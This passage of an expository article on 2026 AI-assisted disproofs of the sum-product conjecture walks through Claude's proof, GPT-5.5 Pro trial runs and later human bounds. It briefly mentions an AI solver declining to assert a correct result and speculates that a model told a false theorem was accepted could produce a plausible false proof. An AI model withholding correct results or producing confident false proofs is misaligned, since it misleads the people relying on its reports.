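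Any lattice point of 2Q that the procedure passed over is close to a chosen point y, since otherwise its small cube would have fitted as well. More exactly, it lies in a copy of Q centred at y. Because y belongs to the lattice, this copy contains exactly as many lattice points as Q itself. So 2Q has at most 5^d times as many lattice points as Q, and

|AA| ≤ 5^d·|U|·|X|².

Doubling the sides of a box in d − 1 dimensions multiplies its volume by only 2^(d−1), so the factor 5^d is generous. In Q(√2), widening the range of logarithms from 10 to 20 roughly doubles the number of units, from 46 to 90, while the lemma allows a factor of 25.

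### Why no two products coincide

The bound on products helps only if A has |U|·|X| elements, so the proof must exclude collisions. Claude's proof differs at this step from the human proof, which places all its algebraic integers close together and uses the golden-ratio lemma.

Suppose that ux = u′x′, and let w = u/u′. Then w is a unit, and wx = x′. Since x and x′ both leave remainder 1 on division by m, so does w. If w is not 1, then w − 1 = mβ for some nonzero algebraic integer β. The norm of β, the product of its coordinates, is a nonzero whole number, so the norm of w − 1 is at least m^d in absolute value.

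But w is a ratio of two units from U, so its coordinates are at most e^(2Θ) in absolute value, and those of w − 1 are at most e^(2Θ) + 1, which is less than m. The norm of w − 1 is the product of its d coordinates, so it is below m^d, a contradiction. So w = 1, and therefore u = u′ and x = x′. This step is the only reason for choosing m slightly above e^(2Θ).

For example, in Q(√2) with m = 4, the first three powers of 1 + √2 are 1 + √2, 3 + 2√2 and 7 + 5√2, and none leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The fourth power does, since 17 + 12√2 = 1 + 4(4 + 3√2), but its first coordinate is about 34. A unit other than 1 can satisfy the congruence only if one of its coordinates is large. So if no two units in U have a ratio with a coordinate that large, collisions cannot happen.

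In the thread on X, Alpöge describes this as p-adic rather than archimedean repulsion. Archimedean size is ordinary absolute value. In the human proof, a collision would produce a unit close to 1 in every real coordinate, which the golden-ratio lemma shows is impossible for units other than 1. In Claude's construction, a collision would produce a unit close to 1 in the p-adic sense, because the huge number m would divide its difference from 1, and such a unit cannot have moderate real coordinates. The description is literally correct if m is a power of a single prime, and the proof would work equally well with m replaced by 2^23,381, the first power of 2 that is large enough.

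In Huang's comparison of ten disproofs, no other proof prevents collisions in this way. The argument is also more general than the golden-ratio lemma, whose proof uses the fact that squares of real numbers are never negative. The congruence argument uses only norms and absolute values, so it also works in fields with non-real embeddings.

### From 0.49 per degree to a power saving

With collisions excluded, |A| = |U|·|X|, and the sizes per degree are as follows, leaving out corrections that fade as d grows.

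| Quantity | Logarithm per degree |
|---|---|
| Regulator R | at most 6.90 |
| Units in U | at least 2.10 |
| Integers in X | 24,334 to 24,340 |
| Elements of A | at least 24,336 |
| Ordered pairs of elements of A | at least 48,672 |
| Sums in A+A | at most 48,650 |

The sumset is smaller than |A|² by about 22 per degree. Divided by 24,340, this is a saving of about 0.0009 in the exponent.

The saving for products is much smaller. Dividing |A|² = |U|²·|X|² by the product set's upper bound, 5^d·|U|·|X|², leaves |U|/5^d. In logarithms, the units contribute at least 2.10 per degree and the doubling of the box subtracts log 5 ≈ 1.61, so the net gain is at least 0.49 per degree. The product set is therefore smaller than |A|² by a factor of at least about 1.63^d.

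Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, uses a simpler problem to explain why such a modest gain per dimension is enough. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 sums but only 25 differences. The vectors with d coordinates, all taken from this set, have 26^d sums and 25^d differences. In every dimension, the number of sums is therefore the number of differences raised to the power of about 1.012, so the advantage does not shrink as the sets grow. These sets of vectors lie in d-dimensional space, and number fields produce the same effect on the real line.

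For Claude's sets, 0.49 divided by 24,340 is about 0.00002. The saving in the theorem is half of that, 0.00001, which leaves room for the smaller terms. In the document, the amounts per degree are 1.61 for doubling the unit box, 0.24 for the saving (0.00001 times 24,340) and 0.05 as a margin. They add up to 1.90, which is less than 2.10. The difference has to cover corrections that shrink as d grows. It does so once d is at least 100, so the proof uses only fields of degree 100 or more.

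The attempt whose solver declined to assert its result is therefore about as strong as the other, and the two savings appear to differ by a factor of two only because of rounding.

The choice Θ = e^9 is a compromise. There is a gain only if log Θ exceeds 6.90 + 1.61 = 8.51, so Θ must exceed about 5,000. The saving is the gain divided by the size of A per degree. As Θ increases, the gain grows only logarithmically, while the size per degree grows like 3Θ. The best value of log Θ is about 9.5, where the saving is 0.000025.

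### What a larger box does

The size of B is a second free choice. With S = e^s, the proof takes s = 3Θ + 30. Per degree, raising s by 1 adds 1 to the logarithm of the bound on |A+A| and 2 to the logarithm of |A|², so a larger box always helps with sums. The bound on |A+A| falls below |A|² once s exceeds 3Θ by about 7, and Claude's choice of 30 gives the comfortable margin in the table.

B does not affect the gain of 0.49 per degree for products, because |X|² appears both in |A|² and in the bound on |AA|. But a larger B makes A larger, so the same gain is a smaller power of |A|. If s doubled to about 48,680, the sumset would have at most about |A|^1.5 elements, but the saving in the exponent for products would fall from 0.00002 to 0.00001. Increasing s further pushes the size of the sumset towards |A| and the size of the product set towards |A|². Bloom and colleagues state the same trade-off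 for their sets.

The congruence argument requires s to exceed 3Θ because multiplying by units enlarges coordinates by a factor of up to e^Θ, and multiplying by m enlarges them by another factor of e^(2Θ) without adding any elements to X. The golden-ratio lemma needs no such multiplier, so with it s would only have to exceed Θ by a constant. The attempt that was never asserted also uses a box of about that size, by choosing its integers one at a time. Claude's way of preventing collisions is very short, but it makes the final saving about three times smaller than it could have been.

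The saving is larger than in the human proof because of Claude's product bound, even though Claude's fields have a root discriminant nearly 25 times as large. Claude's covering argument compares the doubled box of units directly with the original one, so it uses the regulator bound only once, while the human estimate uses it twice. As a result, Claude's bound on products becomes useful when the logarithms of the units run beyond about 5,000, compared with 419,531 for the human bound.

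The degree of the field must grow with the sets, as in the human construction. The theorem of Lemley and Chew also rules out a single fixed field for Claude's sets, because it applies to any set of algebraic integers whose coordinates are at most a fixed power of the set's size, and X meets this condition.

### The first example, and the age of the tools

In its closing remarks, Claude says the first counterexample has roughly e^(2.4 million) elements. That is the size for a field of degree 100, the lowest degree the estimates allow, but the tower contains no field of that degree. F₀ has degree 2, and F₁ has degree at least 256 because it contains the square roots of all eight prime factors of D. The first set in the family therefore has at least about e^(6.2 million) elements, a number with about 2.7 million digits. The error does not affect the theorem, which is about infinitely many sets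 and does not specify their sizes.

No computer could ever list such a set, but the proof doesn't require listing it. The proof uses volume arguments to show that the units and integers exist, so it doesn't identify any particular elements of A except trivial ones.

The document describes all the results it uses as classical and unconditional, meaning that none depends on an unproved hypothesis such as the Riemann hypothesis. They are Dirichlet's theorem on units, the counting theorems of Minkowski and van der Corput, the class number formula, Gauss's genus theory, the Golod–Shafarevich criterion and Louboutin's bound. Only Louboutin's bound, from 2000–2001, is less than sixty years old, and the inequality R ≤ Δ can replace it. The newest result the proof needs is then the Golod–Shafarevich theorem of 1964, published twelve years before Erdős first published the question.

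Claude also predicts in its remarks that fields with smaller root discriminant and tighter counting would improve the saving by several orders of magnitude. With a root discriminant of 857.57, the value in the human paper, and the best Θ for it, the same argument gives a saving of about 0.00018, roughly eighteen times the figure in the theorem. Any further improvement would have to come from tighter counting.

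The theorem is compatible with the known lower bounds, which guarantee only an exponent slightly above 4/3, while the upper bounds for the sets here have exponents just below 2. The proof also doesn't conflict with theorems showing that a very small sumset forces a nearly maximal product set, because the sumset here is far from small.

### Who has checked the proof

No mathematician appears to have published a line-by-line check of Claude's document. Outside Anthropic, Huang comes closest to vouching for the proof publicly, by reporting an independent check of "all proofs". That remark appears in a statement about AI assistance with the proofs that GPT-5.5 Pro generated, so it may cover only those.

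This matters less than it would for a long or delicate proof. The document is eight pages long, its steps are short, and its inequalities hold by comfortable margins. The human disproof also shows independently that the conjecture is false. An error in Claude's proof would therefore affect what Claude achieved and the constant 0.00001, but the conjecture would still be false.

Claude's proof does not appear to have a Lean version. The human disproof has one, with a single gap. According to Morrison, in *Martinet's asymptotically-good totally real towers*, that version assumes as an axiom that, for some constant C, there are totally real fields of arbitrarily high degree d with discriminant at most C^d. As of June 2026, nobody had proved this statement in Lean, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacked the necessary tower construction. Claude's tower over Q(√111,546,435)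 would give the statement with C = 21,124, but it depends on the same theory that Mathlib lacked. The one-page unit distance disproof, which Reservoir lists as fully checked in Lean, does not need that theory.

The rest of Claude's argument would be much easier to formalise. The packing bound, the covering argument and the congruence step use little beyond norms and volumes, and the Lean version of the human disproof must already contain results similar to the first two. It does not contain the congruence argument, and its theorem shows only that some positive saving exists, so we cannot use it to confirm Claude's figure of 0.00001.

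## GPT-5.5 on the same conjecture, with a hint and without one

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has also disproved the sum-product conjecture, under two very different sets of instructions. On 3 June 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI published a transcript in which the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the model the unit distance proof and told it to use the same approach. In July Huang reported eight runs in which the model had no such hint, though it did have the information that the conjecture was false. GPT-5.5 Pro was publicly available before the human disproof appeared, and Huang published the code, the prompts and all the model's outputs. These runs therefore provide a success rate and a cost, which Anthropic did not report for Claude.

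### A transcript with the method supplied

Bubeck posted on X about eight hours after Alpöge announced Claude's disproof, judging by the timestamps encoded in the two posts' identifiers.

The unit distance proof contains most of the hard parts of the sum-product problem, especially the fields of growing degree. It still takes some thought to find a set with few sums and few products inside those fields. Huang groups the proof from the transcript with those built from units, so it moved away from the split primes used in the proof it started from.

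Huang calls the transcript a human-guided test rather than an autonomous discovery. This seems right, because Alexeev's instruction gave GPT-5.5 Pro the decisive idea. The human authors had read the same unit distance proof, and their first contribution was to see that its method might work for sums and products, a step the model didn't have to take. One could count the instruction as part of the problem, since "autonomous" excludes only help that comes after the problem has been posed, but then the problem statement would itself contain the decisive idea. The transcript is still evidence that the model can apply a technique from one problem to another when someone tells it to, and a good deal of ordinary mathematical research consists of applying techniques in this way.

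### Eight runs from the statement of the theorem

Huang used the snapshot of GPT-5.5 Pro dated 23 April 2026, with web search and all other tools switched off. Given that date, the model could not have learned of the human sum-product paper. Unlike the human authors, it also could not have known about the unit distance disproof, which OpenAI announced on 20 May.

The system that Huang calls an agent is a single conversation with three prompts. The first states the theorem that the human authors had proved, says that it disproves the conjecture, and asks for the most promising approach, a step-by-step plan and an honest list of the remaining gaps. The second asks for a complete and rigorous proof and allows the model to change its approach. The third tells the model to look for errors in its proof, fix them and write a final version. Only the theorem and the remark after it concern sums and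 products, so the rest of the text could be reused for any other theorem.

Unlike Alpöge's harness, Huang's setup had no parallel copies and no separate referees. Huang set the model's reasoning effort to "xhigh" and ran the conversation eight times from the beginning. The table gives the number of reasoning tokens, in thousands, which are the pieces of text the model generated before answering.

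| Trial | Plan | Proof | Review | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 162.0 | Correct, with units |
| 2 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 182.2 | Incomplete |
| 3 | 51.1 | 31.8 | 16.1 | 99.0 | Correct, with units |
| 4 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 16.5 | 148.5 | Correct, without units |
| 5 | 68.3 | 25.2 | 17.6 | 111.1 | Correct, with units |
| 6 | 62.8 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 109.7 | Correct, with units |
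| 7 | 60.1 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 131.8 | Correct, without units |
| 8 | 54.8 | 39.6 | 20.6 | 115.0 | Correct, with units |

Seven of the eight trials ended in a correct proof. The trials used an average of 132.4k reasoning tokens each, or about 100,000 words of ordinary English. Including the tokens from the failed trial, GPT-5.5 used 151.3k tokens per correct proof.

In trial 2 the model did not finish the argument, and it identified the remaining gap. Huang had told it that the theorem was true and had asked twice for a complete proof. This made reporting the gap harder, because a confident answer with a weak step would have looked like what the user wanted. One case can't establish how reliably the model reports failure.

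### What the token counts show

The planning round used between 51k and 71k tokens in every trial, and it doesn't distinguish the failed trial, trial 2, from the successful ones. Trial 2 used 61.8k tokens in that round, almost exactly the average. According to Huang, the plans in trials 1 and 2 both went in the wrong direction. The model corrected course in the second round of trial 1, using 71.6k tokens, but failed to do so in trial 2, where it used 64.0k.

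Huang attributes the large variation in second-round token counts to the quality of the plan, because after a good plan the model mostly has to fill in details. The choice of proof may also matter. The four trials with units and a sound plan (3, 5, 6 and 8) averaged 31.5k tokens in the second round, while the two without units needed 61.9k and 57.7k. Those two proofs depend on a harder counting argument, described below. A high second-round count may therefore mean that the model chose a more laborious route, and not necessarily that it was stuck.

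In the review round, the seven successful trials used between 14.0k and 20.6k tokens. Trial 2, the only failure, used 56.4k because the model was still trying to complete the proof. Huang compares this to chess, where a player who has found the winning plan moves quickly. A long review might be an easy warning sign to check before anyone has read the proofs, but this is only a guess based on one failure.

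### How far eight trials go

GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in seven of eight runs, a rate of 87.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 98 per cent. (A more conservative method gives 47 to 99.7 per cent.) The model may therefore fail nearly half the time with these prompts. This hardly matters in practice, because even if the true rate were only 53 per cent, three runs would produce at least one correct proof about nine times in ten. The average number of tokens per correct proof would rise to about 250k.

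The range reflects only random variation between runs, not possible errors in Huang's judgement of the seven proofs. Huang reports verifying all seven independently, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro to help understand them, and thanks an OpenAI employee for free access to a ChatGPT Pro account. The outputs are published, so others can check the proofs themselves, and anyone with access to the same snapshot can repeat the trials.

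Huang concludes from these results that, in hindsight, an autonomous disproof was well within a public model's reach before people found one. This is better evidence for an "overhang" than Anthropic's report on Claude, because GPT-5.5 is older and the conditions can be inspected. However, Huang's conclusion depends partly on hindsight.

### What knowing the answer is worth

In the system prompt, the instructions given at the start of each conversation, Huang told the model that the theorem had recently been proved and that mathematicians had accepted it. Besides pointing toward a disproof of the conjecture, this revealed that somebody had found a proof with the tools of 2026. The theorem is about real numbers, where the conjecture fails, so the model had no reason to work on whole numbers, where the question is still open.

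On the figures above, Huang's remedy of separate runs for a proof and a disproof would take about 300k tokens per correct disproof, which is still very little. Whether it works depends on how the prompts are worded. Suppose one run receives Huang's prompts unchanged and the other receives the same prompts with the opposite theorem. Both include the assurance that mathematicians have accepted the result, which is false in one of them. The run for a disproof is then identical to Huang's, so the success rate carries over and Huang is right about the computation. Anyone could have done this in late April, when the assurance would have been false in both runs and the model could not have detected this.

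The other run is a problem because a model that believes a false theorem has been proved and accepted may well produce a plausible proof of it. Someone then has to work out which of two contradictory documents contains the mistake. Trial 2 gives some hope that GPT-5.5 Pro would report a gap instead, but the theorem in that trial was true, and Huang did not test the model on a false one.

Suppose instead that both prompts are truthful, one asking for a proof and the other for a disproof. The model then knows which way to look, but it also knows that experts expect it to fail. This was the obstacle in *An unconditional chain, not asserted*, whose solver would not assert a correct result. Running such a solver twice as often might only produce more proofs that it won't assert. That was a single attempt by a different system, and its prompt did not ask specifically for a disproof, so it provides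 no number to replace Huang's factor of two. But it suggests that the factor is at least two when the prompt is truthful.

A similar dispute had already arisen over unit distances. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, a newsletter essay written soon after OpenAI announced its disproof, describes how the mathematician Xiao Ma got the public GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce it. By the essay's account, Ma's only real help was to tell the model that a disproof was already known, ask it for a few profound ideas and have it expand one of them. The essay argues that if the older model needed only the news that the problem had been solved, the newer model's only advance may have been that it didn't need that news. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a stronger model makes such discoveries easier.

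The essay argues that companies should test older models as controls before presenting a discovery as a sign of new ability. Huang's experiment is such a control for the claims about Claude Mythos, and the older model succeeded when told that the problem had been solved. That hint matters, however, because nobody can truthfully give it for a problem that is still open.

Part of the benefit may come from encouragement, which can be given for any problem and had already helped Barreto and Price with GPT-5.2. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used its later model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for more than half a century, with a prompt that told the model not to give up. That prompt contained no information about the answer, because no one knew it. If Huang's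 assurance helped mainly by making the model persist, an honest prompt could do the same. Running the eight trials again with encouragement but without the assurance would test this.

However the prompt is worded, the choice of problem still affects the result, because Huang chose a conjecture that had just been disproved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead used 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom picked for interest and difficulty from 652 open ones. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem, without being told which to expect. GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger model than GPT-5.5 Pro, solved two of the 68 (3 per cent). This gives an idea of the odds when nobody has sorted the problems by outcome first. It isn't a fair measure of the hint's effect, since the problems are different, those still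 open are presumably harder, and a Lean proof demands more than a written one.

A wider search would have been computationally feasible. Running Huang's agent in both directions on all 652 problems would take about 170 million reasoning tokens, if each run used as many as it did here. It would also produce 1,304 answers to check, most of them presumably wrong or incomplete. If the answers had to be written in Lean, as Adamczewski and Bloom require, a computer could check them.

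### Ten proofs compared

Huang compares the seven new proofs with the human proof, Claude's proof and the one from Alexeev's transcript. All ten known disproofs begin with totally real fields of growing degree and bounded root discriminant. Alexeev supplied this starting point, but GPT-5.5 Pro had to find it on its own in Huang's runs.

Eight of the ten multiply a set U of units by a set P of algebraic integers. Seven of these also bound the size of the product set as the human authors did, by |UU|·|P|². They differ in how they handle collisions.

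| Proof | Way round collisions |
|---|---|
| Human proof, trial 5 | Units other than 1 cannot be close to 1 in every coordinate |
| Claude | A congruence modulo a large whole number |
| Trial 8 | A generic translate of P |
| Alexeev's transcript, trial 1, trial 3 | Three further methods, all different |
| Trial 6 | Collisions allowed |
| Trials 4 and 7 | No units, so the question does not arise |

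Trial 5 is therefore very similar to the human proof by Bloom and colleagues, but no trial uses anything close to the congruence in *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over R*. The seven proofs use six different methods, which suggests that collisions were never the real obstacle. This variety also makes it hard to believe that GPT-5.5 Pro was reproducing something from its training data.

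Huang singles out trial 8 as particularly elegant. Its idea is to add the same whole number q to every element of P. Suppose that this leaves a collision, u(q + p) = u′(q + p′), with u and u′ different. Then

q·(u − u′) = u′p′ − up,

and only one value of q can satisfy this. Since U and P are finite, there are only finitely many such equations, so all but finitely many choices of q avoid every collision. In Q(√2), for example, a set P containing 1 and 1 + √2 causes a collision because (1 + √2)·1 = 1·(1 + √2). After the shift, the two products are (1 + √2)(q + 1) and q + 1 + √2, and they differ by q√2. Any q other than 0 separates them.

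We can choose q small enough to keep the sumset from becoming too large. Let the elements of U have coordinates of size at most e^Y, and those of P coordinates of size at most X. The difference u − u′ is a nonzero algebraic integer, so it has size at least 1 in some coordinate, and in that coordinate u′p′ − up has size at most 2X·e^Y. Hence every bad q is at most 2X·e^Y, whatever the degree. Taking q just above this bound gives a box like the human authors' but further from zero, and the golden-ratio lemma is no longer necessary. However, the saving is smaller than with that lemma. In the terms used for Claude's proof, the logarithm of |A| per degree has to exceed about 2Y, compared with Y for the golden-ratio lemma and 3Y for the congruence.

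The proof from trial 6 uses only the obvious lower bound |A| ≥ |P| and never shows that A has about |U|·|P| elements. With only that lower bound, the usual bound on the product set, |UU|·|P|², is useless because it is larger than |P|², so the model controlled the product set by a separate argument.

### Counterexamples without units

In trials 4 and 7 the model took a single set of algebraic integers, namely all those whose coordinates lie in a suitable region of d-dimensional space. For a small positive number p and a scale T, let B_p(T) be the set of points (y₁, ..., y_d) with

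|y₁|^p + ... + |y_d|^p ≤ d·T^p.

This is a region of L^p type. For p = 2 it would be a ball, but for p below 1 it has long spikes along the axes, so a point can have a very large coordinate if the others are small enough. With d = 2, p = 1/2 and T = 4, the square roots of the absolute values of the two coordinates must add up to at most 4. The points (4, 4) and (16, 0) belong to the region, but (9, 4) does not.

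Two inclusions show what addition and multiplication do to such a region. The first concerns sums:

B_p(T) + B_p(T) ⊆ B_p(2^(1/p)·T).

It holds because |x + y|^p is at most |x|^p + |y|^p when p is at most 1, as in √(9 + 16) = 5 ≤ 3 + 4. Adding this up over all coordinates gives at most 2d·T^p, which is d times the p-th power of 2^(1/p)·T. The second concerns products, taken coordinate by coordinate:

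B_p(T) · B_p(T) ⊆ B_(p/2)(T²).

Since |x_j·y_j|^(p/2) = |x_j|^(p/2)·|y_j|^(p/2), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the sum of these terms over all coordinates is at most √((Σ|x_j|^p)·(Σ|y_j|^p)). This is at most d·T^p, which equals d·(T²)^(p/2).

What remains is to count the algebraic integers in the three regions. When T is large, their number is close to the volume divided by √Δ, up to a factor per dimension that tends to 1. For small p, the volume of B_p(T) is about (T·√(8π/p))^d. With D for the root discriminant, this gives approximately

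|A|² ≈ (8π·T²/(p·D))^d and |AA| ≤ (T²·√(16π/(p·D)))^d.

The scale T cancels when |AA| is compared with |A|², and |AA| is smaller by a factor of about √(4π/(p·D)) per dimension. This factor exceeds 1 when p is below 4π/D. For D = 857.57, the value in the human paper, p must be less than about 0.0147, and p = 0.005 gives a factor of 1.71 per dimension, close to the 1.63 in Claude's proof. Choosing T large enough then makes |A+A| small relative to |A|², because the bound on |A+A| grows like T^d while |A|² grows like T^(2d). This growth eventually outweighs the factor 2^(1/p) in the bound, which is 2^200 for p = 0.005.

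These proofs do not need Dirichlet's theorem on units or a bound on the regulator, but Huang points out that the counting is more technical. Minkowski's theorem and related results apply to convex regions such as boxes, and a region with spikes is not convex.

The units are still present implicitly, however. The definition of B_p(T) requires a certain average of the coordinates' sizes, the power mean with exponent p, to be at most T. As p shrinks to 0, this average tends to the geometric mean, and the condition becomes a bound of T^d on the norm. This bound suits products well because norms multiply. But infinitely many algebraic integers satisfy it, because multiplying a nonzero one by any unit leaves the size of its norm unchanged. A small positive p keeps the set finite while still including many of these multiples, so it replaces the explicit multiplication by units that the human authors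 and Claude used.

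## What mathematicians have since proved about sums and products

The disproofs of May and June 2026 show that the best possible sum-product exponent for real numbers is below 2. They do not determine its value or settle the conjecture for whole numbers. Mathematicians have since made progress on both questions, often with help from AI models.

### An upper bound of 1.95835

In October, Zhang, Zeng and Wang (2026) proved an upper bound of 1.95835 on the real exponent in *Ideal-Smooth Sets and an Explicit Upper Bound for the Real Sum-Product Exponent*. This appears to be the best upper bound so far.

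| Date in 2026 | Proof | Exponent | Root discriminant of the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Bloom and colleagues | 1.99999913 | 857.57 |
| 28 May | Althoefer, with GPT-5.5 | 1.999281 | 857.57 |
| 3 June | Claude | 1.99999 | 21,124 |
| October | Zhang and colleagues | 1.95835 | 84.4 |

Claude's exponent was never the record, because Althoefer had improved the human bound in a four-page note six days before Alpöge's announcement. Althoefer used the same sets but estimated their sizes more carefully. He bounded the number of products of two units by 5^(d−1)·|G|, using a covering argument much like the one in Claude's proof, and lowered the bound on the regulator from 857.57^d to 103^d. The estimate for products then becomes useful once the logarithms of the units extend beyond 515 instead of 419,531, so much smaller sets are enough. The logarithm of |A| per degree falls from about 1,140,406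 to 1,432, and the saving in the exponent grows roughly 800-fold.

The theorem in the note gives only the rounded exponent 1.9993. With the best parameters, the same calculation yields 1.999281, which *Sum-product exponent for the reals* lists as unverified.

### Small primes return

Zhang and colleagues combine units with the split primes that the human authors had dropped. Their sets have the form HP, where P is again a box of algebraic integers far from zero. H consists of numbers whose prime factors all come from a chosen list of small prime ideals, with bounded exponents.

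In Q(√2), for example, 7 factorises as (3 + √2)(3 − √2). H could contain all products u·(3 + √2)^a·(3 − √2)^b with u from a set of units and a + b at most 10. There are 66 such pairs (a, b), and products of two elements of H have only 231 possible exponent pairs. The two primes therefore increase the saving in the products by a factor of 66²/231, or about 19.

But extra prime factors also make the numbers larger, and a larger box contains more sums. For a saving of σ in the exponent, including a prime ideal of norm W helps only if W is below 2^(1/σ), which is about 16.9 million for σ = 0.04165. In logarithms, each prime ideal of norm 7 adds about 1.86 to the margin in the estimates, while one of norm a million adds only 0.13.

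A field of degree d can have as many as d prime ideals of norm 7, whereas the whole numbers have only the prime 7. The proof needs a tower of fields in which the number of small prime ideals grows in proportion to d. Zhang and colleagues obtain one by adding up to 168 million relations to the group of symmetries. Most of these relations set the 32nd power of some element equal to 1, and they count for so little in the Golod–Shafarevich criterion that the tower is still infinite.

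The fields also have much smaller root discriminants than before, because the proof does not require every embedding to be real. A set of real numbers needs only one real embedding. The golden-ratio lemma does require real coordinates, so the proof replaces it with a similar argument about w + 1/w − 2, which also works for complex coordinates. This argument requires that no element of P be divisible by a chosen prime ideal, since otherwise a collision might not produce a unit w. Allowing complex embeddings lets the tower start from a field of degree 10 with root discriminant below 84.4, a tenth of the value in the human paper.

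Zhang and colleagues also replace the box of units with a region of the same L^p type that GPT-5.5 Pro used in two of Huang's trials, here with p about 0.096. They checked the final inequalities in exact rational arithmetic. By their account, AI tools helped with some computations, literature searches and typesetting, but the mathematical ideas are their own. They don't claim 1.95835 is optimal, and they say the bound on products is probably looser than necessary because it includes a factor of 2 for every prime ideal in the list.

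### How far apart the bounds are

The same three mathematicians hold the record for the lower bound. In September Zhang, Wang and Zeng (2026), in *A Refined Sum-Product Estimate via Higher Energies*, proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

|AA|^204·|A+A|^301 ≥ |A|^675

for every finite set A of real numbers. If both sets have at most |A|^s elements, then 505s must be at least 675, so s is at least 135/101, or about 1.33663. Cushman's record had been 1.33560.

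The proof begins with a theorem of George Shakan, which says that any A is the union of two sets X and Y, each with at least half the elements of A. The theorem also limits the product of two measures, one of X's additive structure and one of Y's multiplicative structure, so they cannot both be large. One inequality shows that X has many sums if its additive structure is weak, and another shows that Y has many sums or products if its multiplicative structure is weak. Multiplying suitable powers of these inequalities and applying Shakan's limit removes both measures.

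The true exponent therefore lies between 1.33663 and 1.95835. Arguments like Solymosi's apply to every finite set of reals, so they cannot prove an exponent above 1.95835 for whole numbers either. *Few Sums of Many Products* (Garaev and Konyagin, November 2026) remarks that nobody has a candidate for the optimal value.

### AA+A+A, and a difference between reals and whole numbers

In June 2026, Roche-Newton, Schildkraut and Warren showed in *More Sum-Product Type Counterexamples* that the human construction also keeps AA+A+A small. This is the set of all numbers ab + c + d with a, b, c and d in A. It contains a shifted copy of AA, obtained by fixing c and d, and a shifted copy of A+A, obtained by fixing a and b. Four free choices could produce about |A|^4 values, but for some constant δ > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers for which AA+A+A has at most |A|^(2−δ) elements.

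To prove this, write each element of A as a unit times an element of P, and take out the units of the first two:

g₁p₁g₂p₂ + g₃p₃ + g₄p₄ = g₁g₂·(p₁p₂ + u₃p₃ + u₄p₄), where u₃ = g₃/(g₁g₂) and u₄ = g₄/(g₁g₂).

Since reciprocals of units are algebraic integers, the bracket is also an algebraic integer. The coordinates of u₃ and u₄ are at most e^(3Y) in absolute value. If X is at least e^(3Y), all three terms in the bracket have coordinates no larger than about X², so the bracket takes at most C^d·|P|² values. The product g₁g₂ takes at most C^d·|G| values. This gives a bound of |A|²/|G| up to a factor C^d, the same as Bloom and colleagues have for AA alone. The two extra summands affect only the constant.

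As a consequence, AA+A need not have nearly |A|² elements, though many experts thought it must. A and A+1 can also both have few products, contrary to a folklore conjecture based on the idea that adding 1 to every element should destroy any multiplicative structure. This is because (a + 1)(b + 1) equals ab + a + b + 1, so the products of A+1 lie in a shifted copy of AA+A+A.

Shakan gave a short proof that the expectation about AA+A is correct for whole numbers. Let A be a set of positive whole numbers with largest element M. Then the numbers Ma + b, with a and b in A, are all different, because two different multiples of M are at least M apart while two values of b differ by less than M. For A = {1, 2, 3}, these are the nine numbers from 4 to 12. So AA+A has at least |A|² elements, and allowing negative numbers lowers this bound by at most a constant factor.

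The exponent for AA+A is therefore exactly 2 over the whole numbers and less than 2 over the reals. As far as Roche-Newton and colleagues know, nobody had previously proved such a difference for any polynomial expression. Shakan's argument requires any two elements of A to be at least 1 apart, which algebraic integers on the number line need not be. The result for AA+A doesn't settle the conjecture for whole numbers, because AA+A can be large while A+A and AA are both small.

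Even over the reals, the method does not make the set A(A+A) of all products a(b + c) small. An earlier theorem shows that A(A+A+A+A) always has at least |A|^(2−o(1)) elements, so a counterexample for A(A+A) would have to behave very differently with two summands than with four. But in the number-field sets, extra summands only enlarge a box by a constant factor per dimension. The three authors say they used generative AI to develop the ideas and wrote the text themselves.

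### Why one number field is not enough

The proof of Lemley and Chew's theorem shows why sets of the form PG cannot be counterexamples inside a single number field.

It first counts the products of pairs of elements of P. In a fixed field, an algebraic integer of limited size can be written in only a few ways as a product of two others of limited size, because few ideals divide it and few units are small enough to turn one factorisation into another. Pairs of elements of P therefore have nearly |P|² distinct products. Any power saving in the products of PG has to come from G, so |G| must be at least some fixed power of |P|.

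But the elements of such a large G vary enormously in size, which makes the sumset large. For example, any two different whole numbers of the form 2^j·p, with j and p between 1 and 50, differ by at least about 2 per cent. So if one member of a pair is less than a hundredth of the other, their sum determines the larger member, and hence both. In a general number field the gaps can be much narrower, and Lemley and Chew bound them from below using theorems by Kunrui Yu and E. M. Matveev on logarithms of algebraic numbers. As G grows, the share of pairs whose members are comparable in size tends to zero, so nearly every pair has its own sum.

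The theorem allows irregular sets P, and G may contain powers of a fixed list of primes as well as units. Adding primes, as in the proof of 1.95835, would therefore not help as long as the field and the list stay the same. The theorem doesn't cover sets of other shapes or lists of primes that grow with the set. *Near-quadratic sum-product estimates in fixed number fields* (Zhang, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for growing lists, provided the number of independent generators grows more slowly than log|A|/log log|A|.

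The evidence is more indirect for sets from different fields of bounded degree, which Lemley and Chew's theorem does not cover. Garaev and Konyagin deduce from work by Jean Bourgain and Mei-Chu Chang that if A lies in a field of degree d, then for every m and every ε > 0 there is an N, depending on m, d and ε but not on the field, such that sums of m terms, each a product of N elements of A, take at least about |A|^(m−ε) values. The conjecture predicts this kind of growth, but the result gives it only after many multiplications.

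### Whole numbers

The conjecture for whole numbers is number 52 in Bloom's online catalogue of Erdős problems. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a disproof. In July, *The Entropic Sum-Product Phenomenon* (2026) described it as open, and both papers on fixed fields, dated 26 and 27 October, treat it as a conjecture. The lower bound of 1.33663 applies to whole numbers too, but no upper bound below 2 is known.

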